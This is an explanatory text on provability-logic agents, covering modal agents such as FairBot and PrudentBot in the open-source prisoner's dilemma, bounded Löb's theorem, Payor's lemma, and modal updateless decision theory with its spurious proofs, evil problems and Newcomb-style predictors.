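FairBot's leniency may also be only a small disadvantage in practice. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of eight programs in which the more successful ones became more common. Nearly all the populations ended in full cooperation, usually with a FairBot of limited proof length surviving alongside CooperateBot. PrudentBot was not among the eight, so the simulations do not compare it with FairBot.

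### Modal agents in general

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a class that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A program X is a modal agent of rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ of rank below k and a fully modalized formula φ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

X's choice thus depends only on what is provable about how Z acts against X and against certain simpler agents. An agent's rank is the number of levels of simpler agents that its definition refers to. This is unrelated to the rank of a world in a Kripke model. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot have rank 0. PrudentBot has rank 1 because its definition refers to DefectBot.

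The fixed point theorem determines the outcome of every match between modal agents. X(Y) depends on Y(X) and on Y's actions against the simpler agents that X consults, and the same holds for Y(X) with the roles reversed. Solving the matches with simpler agents first leaves two equivalences, for X(Y) and Y(X), in which every reference to either action lies inside a box. They therefore have a unique letterless solution.

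The outcome therefore depends only on the agents' formulas, not on the details of their code. More generally, a modal agent treats any two opponents alike if PA proves that they always act alike. CliqueBot cooperates with itself but not with a rewritten copy that behaves the same way, so it is not a modal agent.

PrudentBot has to consult another agent because no agent of rank 0 can cooperate mutually with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. Suppose X has rank 0 and formula φ. CooperateBot always cooperates, so X(CB) ↔ φ(⊤). FairBot cooperates with X exactly when □X(FB) holds, so X(FB) ↔ φ(□X(FB)). If X and FairBot cooperate with each other, PA proves X(FB), and hence □X(FB). Then φ(□X(FB)) is equivalent to φ(⊤), so X cooperates with CooperateBot too.

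### Obstacles to a best agent

No program does best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program's code. Barasz and colleagues hoped that PrudentBot might at least be optimal among modal agents in some useful sense, but they found three obstacles.

Modal agents can punish good behavior. TrollBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot. In general, if two modal agents act differently against at least one modal agent, then some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

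JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, whatever X does to JustBot. A program that cooperates with FairBot's exact code and defects against everything else can therefore exploit JustBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because JustBot and FairBot act alike against every opponent and a modal agent must treat them the same.

The last obstacle is that some opponents are too slow to reveal that they would cooperate. For each number K, WaitFairBot_K (W) follows the rule

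W(X) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(W)).

Every modal agent X that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with W once K is large enough. The authors left out the proof because of its length, but the ranks of worlds show why the result holds. At ranks 0 to K, ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ is false, so W defects just as DefectBot would. X's action at rank K depends only on what W does at lower ranks, so X acts there as it would against DefectBot. For large K, X therefore defects at rank K. Since ¬□ᴷ⊥ is true at rank K, the box in W's rule is false at every higher rank, and W defects there too.

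### Other games

The post *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends modal agents to any finite game by giving each agent one formula per action. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The post proves that this game has no Nash equilibrium when players submit modal agents, even if they choose the agents at random.

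The proof uses an agent called PerseveranceBot, which at each rank plays whatever would have beaten its opponent's choice one rank lower. A modal agent's choice stops changing at some rank, so PerseveranceBot eventually beats it. PerseveranceBot is not itself a modal agent, but a version that stops adjusting after a certain rank is. For any finite set of opponents, some such version beats them all. There are only countably many modal agents, so any probability distribution over them puts probability close to 1 on some finite set. Each player can therefore answer any strategy of the other's with one that wins almost every time, which rules out an equilibrium.

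Equilibria do exist if the agents themselves can randomize their moves, but they may not be good. In one variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoff for exploitation is so high that the players would do best by choosing at random who exploits whom, but no equilibrium between agents of bounded rank achieves this. One commenter thought modal combat "increasingly deprecated" compared with work on logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to statements they have not yet proved or refuted.

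### Limited proof search and uncertainty

Modal agents search through infinitely many possible proofs, which no real program can do. Critch answered this objection with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. He published a revised form as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019). Let □ₖ mean "provable in at most k characters". If a suitable system proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k, it also proves p(k) for all k above some threshold. Two FairBots that search proofs of up to k characters therefore cooperate when k is large enough. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem.

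Duclaux and colleagues proved the bounded theorem for a specific system in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They also corrected an example in a 2022 paper by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, in which a program called DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and it always defects when k is large. Any proof that DIMCID defects also proves this conditional, because the "if" part is then false, and proving the conditional makes DIMCID defect. It follows from the bounded Löb theorem that DIMCID defects. Whether a bounded PrudentBot cooperates with itself is still open. It depends on whether the system can prove, in about k symbols, that no proof of about that length leads to a contradiction.

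Another objection is that Löbian cooperation is fragile. Demski (2025), in *Comparing Payor & Löb*, points out that it can depend on whether an agent uses PA or a slightly stronger system, even if the agent is confident that both are sound, and that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilities. A lemma of James Payor's may help. Critch's *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) states it as follows: if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x. The proof is short:

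1. x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □x → x, from line 2 and the hypothesis.
4. □(□x → x), from line 3 by necessitation.
5. x, from line 4 and the hypothesis.

If x is "everyone cooperates", the hypothesis of Payor's Lemma holds for a group whose members all cooperate if □x → x is provable. In GL the lemma adds nothing to Löb's theorem, which makes □(□x → x) equivalent to □x. But the lemma's proof uses neither the diagonal lemma nor □A → □□A, so it might still work if probability replaces provability. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, a 2023 post, offered a probabilistic version, though its author later called its framing "somewhat confused". Demski had not found a way to turn the lemma into a decision procedure that works with probabilities.

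## Modal updateless decision theory

The agents in the last section prove theorems about an opponent. An agent can also prove theorems about its whole environment, which may include an opponent.

The usual test case is Newcomb's problem. A player may take two closed boxes or only the second. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the player to take only that box ("one-boxing"), and is empty otherwise. Causal decision theory, the standard academic account of rational choice, evaluates an action only by what it physically causes. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so the theory recommends taking both. Players who do so get $1,000, while one-boxers get $1,000,000. Causal decision theory also recommends defecting against an exact copy of oneself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. As Soares and Fallenstein point out in *Two Attempts to Formalize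 Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, this ignores that the two copies cannot act differently.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, treats a choice as the output of an algorithm and takes into account everything that depends on that output, including what copies and predictors do. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes Dai's version, in which the agent compares policies, which are rules that assign an action to each possible observation. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility, assuming that its algorithm always follows that policy. The theory is "updateless" because the agent does not revise its beliefs based on its observations before choosing. Yudkowsky writes in *Updateless decision theories* that this makes no difference in normal problems but lets an agent resist simple forms of blackmail.

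The assumption is hard to interpret because a deterministic algorithm has only one output, and assuming any other output contradicts a mathematical fact.

### Spurious proofs and the chicken rule

Slepnev gave a precise version in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), based on an idea he shared with Vladimir Nesov. The universe is a program U that returns a payoff and calls the agent A as a subroutine. A has access to the source code of both programs and can use a halting oracle to check whether PA proves a given statement. For each action a, it searches for a payoff u such that PA proves "if A()=a, then U()=u". It then takes the action with the highest u.

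This rule is not safe by itself. If PA proves that A will not take some action, then PA also proves, for every payoff, that the action leads to that payoff, because an implication with a false "if" part is true. Such proofs are called spurious.

Benson-Tilsen shows how spurious proofs can do harm when A chooses between $5 and $10. Suppose PA proves that A takes the $5. Then PA also proves that if A takes the $10, it gets nothing. If A finds that proof before the proof that taking the $10 pays $10, it compares $5 with nothing and takes the $5. So if PA proves that A takes the $5, A takes it. When PA can verify this reasoning, it proves by Löb's theorem that A takes the $5, and A ends up with the smaller sum. PA can verify the reasoning only if A's code reveals enough about the order in which A would find proofs.

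In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), a separate program searches for a proof of the statement X, "action 1 pays 5 and anything else pays at most 5", and passes it to the agent, which acts on any valid proof it receives. Action 2 would pay 10. But if X is provable, the agent takes action 1, which makes X true. By Löb's theorem X is provable, so the agent gets 5 instead of 10, even though it checks that each proof is valid.

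Nesov's remedy was the "chicken rule". A first checks whether PA proves that A will not take some action, and if so, takes that action at once. Since PA proves no falsehoods, the rule is never triggered, so PA cannot rule out any of A's actions.

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs A, PA can prove from U's code that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. If PA also proved some other payoff for one-boxing, it would prove that A does not one-box, and the chicken rule excludes that. A therefore compares the right amounts and one-boxes.

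Benson-Tilsen found the rule unattractive because it makes the agent deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge, and because the agent might delete the rule if it could edit its own code. But he also proved that something like it is unavoidable for a simple class of agents that search through the possible payoffs of each action in a known order. The only search order guaranteed to give the best result starts with the highest possible payoff for every action.

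In *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, Nisan Stiennon, writing as Nisan (2012), replaced Slepnev's programs with formulas of PA. Stiennon's agent has two actions, C and D. If PA proves that the agent will take one of them, the agent takes the other. Otherwise, it chooses C if, for some numbers a > b, PA proves that C yields payoff a and D yields payoff b. If there is no such proof, it chooses D. This agent cooperates with a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

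Stiennon's first proof of this used Löb's theorem, which Slepnev thought should be unnecessary. A later proof avoids the theorem by using the converse Barcan formula, □∀x F(x) → ∀x □F(x), for which Stiennon cites chapter 17 of Boolos's book. The formula means that if PA proves that every number has a property, then for each number, PA proves that it has the property. Stiennon needed quantifiers because the payoffs could be any numbers, but GL is enough when the list of outcomes is fixed and finite.

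### The modal version

Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, moved the whole construction into GL. The post carries a 2017 date, but readers were already commenting on it in November 2014. It starts from the formula

A ↔ □(A → O).

The sentence A is true if the agent acts, and the sentence O is true if it gets what it wants. The agent acts exactly when PA proves that A implies O.

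Slepnev's slides *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals* use the example of an agent offered chocolate. If the agent gets chocolate for saying yes, then O ↔ A. The formula becomes A ↔ □(A → A), so A is equivalent to ⊤, and the agent says yes and gets the chocolate. If it gets chocolate for saying no, then O ↔ ¬A, and the formula reduces to A ↔ □¬A. The fixed point is □⊥, which is false, so the agent says no and again gets the chocolate.

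The general algorithm, modal UDT, handles any finite number of actions and outcomes:

1. Go through the outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome, go through the actions in a fixed order. If PA proves that taking the action implies the outcome, take that action and stop.
3. If no such proof exists, take a default action.

An "action" can also be a whole policy. In the slides, an absent-minded driver passes two intersections that look identical, and must continue at the first and turn off at the second to get home. The driver sees a coin flip at each. One sentence states that the driver continues on heads, and another that the driver continues on tails. The algorithm ranks outcomes by how many of the four possible pairs of flips get the driver home. It makes one of the sentences true and the other false, which succeeds for one pair in four, while a policy that ignores the coin never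 succeeds.

Modal UDT needs no chicken rule because it considers the best outcome first. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, then PA also proves that this action implies the best outcome, so the agent takes the first action for which there is such a proof. Since PA is sound, that action leads to the best outcome. As Fallenstein pointed out in a comment on cousin_it's post, the agent therefore either gets the best outcome or finds no spurious proofs. In the choice between $5 and $10, if taking the $10 comes first in the order of actions, PA proves that the agent takes it. PA then also proves, harmlessly, that taking the $5 would pay $10.

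Soares and Fallenstein note that this protection applies only when the agent reasons about itself. If someone uses the algorithm to find the best action for a program that always picks the worst of three options, the algorithm may recommend the middle one, because PA proves that the program never picks it.

### Decision problems as formulas

In the same comment thread, Fallenstein proposed general definitions of a decision theory and a decision problem. In the form that later work used, with m actions and n outcomes ranked from best to worst, they are:

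- A decision problem is a sequence of formulas P₁, …, Pₙ in the variables a₁, …, aₘ. Pⱼ is the condition for outcome j to occur, and aᵢ stands for "the agent takes action i".
- A decision theory is a sequence of fully modalized formulas T₁, …, Tₘ in the variables u₁, …, uₙ. Tᵢ is the condition for the agent to take action i, and uⱼ stands for "outcome j occurs".

GL must prove that exactly one formula in each sequence is true. Only the decision theory has to be modalized. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains that the universe can run the agent to see what it does, but the agent can only reason about the universe, using proofs.

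Substituting the decision problem's formulas into the decision theory's formulas gives Aᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(P₁(A), …, Pₙ(A)), where every reference to A on the right-hand side is inside a box. By the fixed point theorem, this system has a unique letterless solution, so every decision theory yields exactly one action and one outcome on every decision problem.

A fair problem should reward agents only for what they do, not for how they decide. Formally, a problem is provably extensional if GL proves that two agents who take the same action get the same outcome:

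(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

Here a and b are sequences of action variables, and ↔ applies to each pair of corresponding formulas. Every problem in which the agent's action appears only outside boxes is provably extensional.

### Evil problems

No decision theory does best on every provably extensional problem. For any theory T, there is an "evil" problem that compares the agent's action with the action T takes on this same problem. The agent gets the best outcome if the two actions differ and the second best if they match. T therefore gets the second best, while an agent that always takes some other action gets the best.

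The definition is circular, but the fixed point theorem lets us express T's action as a letterless sequence B. The problem then compares a with B, and a appears only outside boxes, so the problem is provably extensional.

Modal UDT's own evil problem with two actions shows how modal UDT fails. Here "good" is the best outcome and "bad" is the second best. At rank 0 every boxed formula is true, so UDT "proves" that action 1 → good and takes action 1, but the outcome is bad. At rank 1, UDT can no longer prove that action 1 → good. It did not take action 2 at rank 0, so "action 2 → good" holds vacuously there, and UDT takes action 2. The outcome is bad again. From rank 2 upward, UDT can prove only implications that lead to bad, and it takes action 1. In reality, UDT takes action 1, although action 2 would have been good.

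PA+2 can prove that B is action 1. If we keep the problem as it is but let UDT search for proofs in PA+2, it takes action 2 and gets the good outcome.

### The optimality theorem

The same remedy works for every provably extensional problem. Let f(i) be the outcome for an agent that always takes action i. By extensionality, any agent that takes action i gets f(i). Let φ be the conjunction of the sentences "always taking action i leads to f(i)", one for each action. φ is true and letterless. Let modal UDT search for proofs in PA+φ by replacing each □(Aᵢ → Uⱼ) in its definition with □(φ → (Aᵢ → Uⱼ)), where Uⱼ is the sentence that outcome j occurs.

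Theorem: on this problem, modal UDT with PA+φ gets the best outcome that any agent can get.

Let j be the best outcome among the f(i), and let i be the first action that leads to it.

1. PA+φ proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ. If UDT takes action i, it acts like the agent that always takes i. By extensionality it gets the same outcome as that agent, and by φ that outcome is j.
2. The search therefore ends at this pair or an earlier one. If it ends earlier, UDT takes some action that PA+φ proves to imply an outcome at least as good as j.
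3. Since PA is sound and φ is true, UDT really gets that outcome. It cannot be better than j, the best available.

The proof requires only a sound system that proves φ. Since φ is letterless and true, PA+n proves it for every large enough n, so the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ can replace φ. Unlike φ, which seems to give the agent the answer, this axiom contains no information about the particular problem. However, the n needed depends on the problem, because modal UDT with any fixed PA+n still has its own evil problem.

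*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* strengthens this result by proving that, on a provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any given decision theory if modal UDT's proof system can prove what that theory does and what outcome results.

### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that uses proofs

Optimality can fail if the environment contains □A, because two agents may take the same action even though PA can prove this of only one of them. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the second box exactly when PA proves that the agent one-boxes. An agent that always one-boxes gets $1,000,000. An agent that one-boxes if PA is consistent also one-boxes, but PA cannot prove that it does, so this agent gets nothing.

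The table shows what modal UDT does when one-boxing comes first in its order of actions. At each rank, the agent looks for the first implication that holds at all lower ranks. The second box is full if the agent one-boxes at all lower ranks.

| Rank | First implication found | Action | Second box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one-box → $1,001,000 | one-box | full | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | two-box → $1,001,000 | two-box | full | $1,001,000 |
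| 2 | two-box → $1,001,000 | two-box | empty | $1,000 |
| 3 | one-box → $1,000,000 | one-box | empty | $0 |
| 4 and above | none | default | empty | $1,000 or $0 |

At rank 1, "two-box → $1,001,000" holds vacuously, since the agent one-boxed at rank 0. It still holds at rank 2 because it came true at rank 1, but the payoff of $1,000 at rank 2 refutes it. At rank 3 the agent turns to "one-box → $1,000,000", which has been true so far, but the box is now empty. By rank 4 each action has led to two different payoffs, so neither action implies a single payoff.

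In reality, then, modal UDT takes its default action and finds the second box empty. A stronger proof system does not help, because searching in PA+ℓ only repeats the first row ℓ more times before the same sequence.

The result also depends on the order of the actions. If two-boxing comes first, the agent two-boxes at ranks 0 and 1, getting $1,001,000 at rank 0 and $1,000 at rank 1. At rank 2 it one-boxes because "one-box → $1,001,000" is still vacuously true, and it gets nothing. From then on it can prove "one-box → $0" and no implication with a higher payoff, so it one-boxes and gets nothing, regardless of its default action.

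Fallenstein and Nate Soares ran into this problem when they added modal UDT to Barasz and Herreshoff's Haskell program for modal agents. In the program, UDT took its default action, which contradicted a result they thought they had already proved on a whiteboard. They then found an error in their proof, and the corrected proof gave the same result as the program.

A simpler problem shows how modal UDT can misjudge an action it does not take. Action 2 always leads to the middle of three outcomes. Action 1 leads to the best, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it leads to the worst. An agent that always takes action 1 gets the best outcome. Modal UDT, with action 1 first in its order, takes action 1 only at rank 0, which represents the case where PA is inconsistent. Every box is true there, so the outcome is the worst. PA therefore proves that action 1 leads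 to the worst outcome, and UDT takes action 2 instead. Searching for proofs in PA+1 fixes this example, but there is a similar problem for each stronger system.

### Limits that apply to every modal decision theory

Some failures with proof-based predictors do not depend on the details of UDT. Suppose an agent chooses between a and ¬a in two universes. In the first, the outcome is good exactly when PA proves that the agent chooses a, and in the second, exactly when PA proves that it chooses ¬a. A constant agent can win in either universe, but no modal decision theory wins in both. Every box is true at rank 0, so a fully modalized theory makes the same choice at that rank in both universes. If that choice is a, PA does not prove that the agent chooses ¬a in the second universe, and if it is ¬a, PA does not prove that the agent chooses a in the first.

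No theory can win in both universes even if the predictors use PA+100, though a commenter on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* thought one could. Up to rank 100, such predictors make the outcome good in both universes, so a theory still chooses the same action in both at rank 100. To win in both, it would have to choose a at rank 100 in one universe and ¬a in the other.

The post disproves a more hopeful conjecture about an "escalating" form of modal UDT, which moves to the next stronger system PA+k after each failed search so that later searches can rely on the failure of earlier ones. The conjecture was that a predictor using PA+M, with M larger than the number of searches, would always predict this agent correctly, and that the agent would choose the best action given a correct prediction.

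In the first counterexample, action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if PA+M proves that the agent takes action 2, and 0 otherwise. The agent takes action 2, but PA+M cannot prove it, because at rank M, which PA+M does not exclude, the agent takes action 1. In the second counterexample, action 2 still yields 5, but action 1 yields 0 if PA+M proves that the agent takes action 2, and 10 otherwise. The agent again takes action 2, and this time PA+M proves it. The agent gets 5, while an agent that always takes action 1 gets 10.

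A proof-based agent can still do well against a proof-based predictor if it trusts the predictor's proofs and limits its own search. In *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015), the predictor searches through all proofs in PA. The agent searches through proofs in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but only up to a fixed length. ZFC proves that PA is sound. Because the agent's search is finite, PA can prove what the agent does by tracing the computation step by step. ZFC therefore has a short proof that the agent one-boxes exactly when PA proves that it does. The agent concludes that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and takes only the full box. If the agent and the predictor swap methods, the predictor can work out how the agent would respond to each prediction, and the agent two-boxes and gets $1,000.
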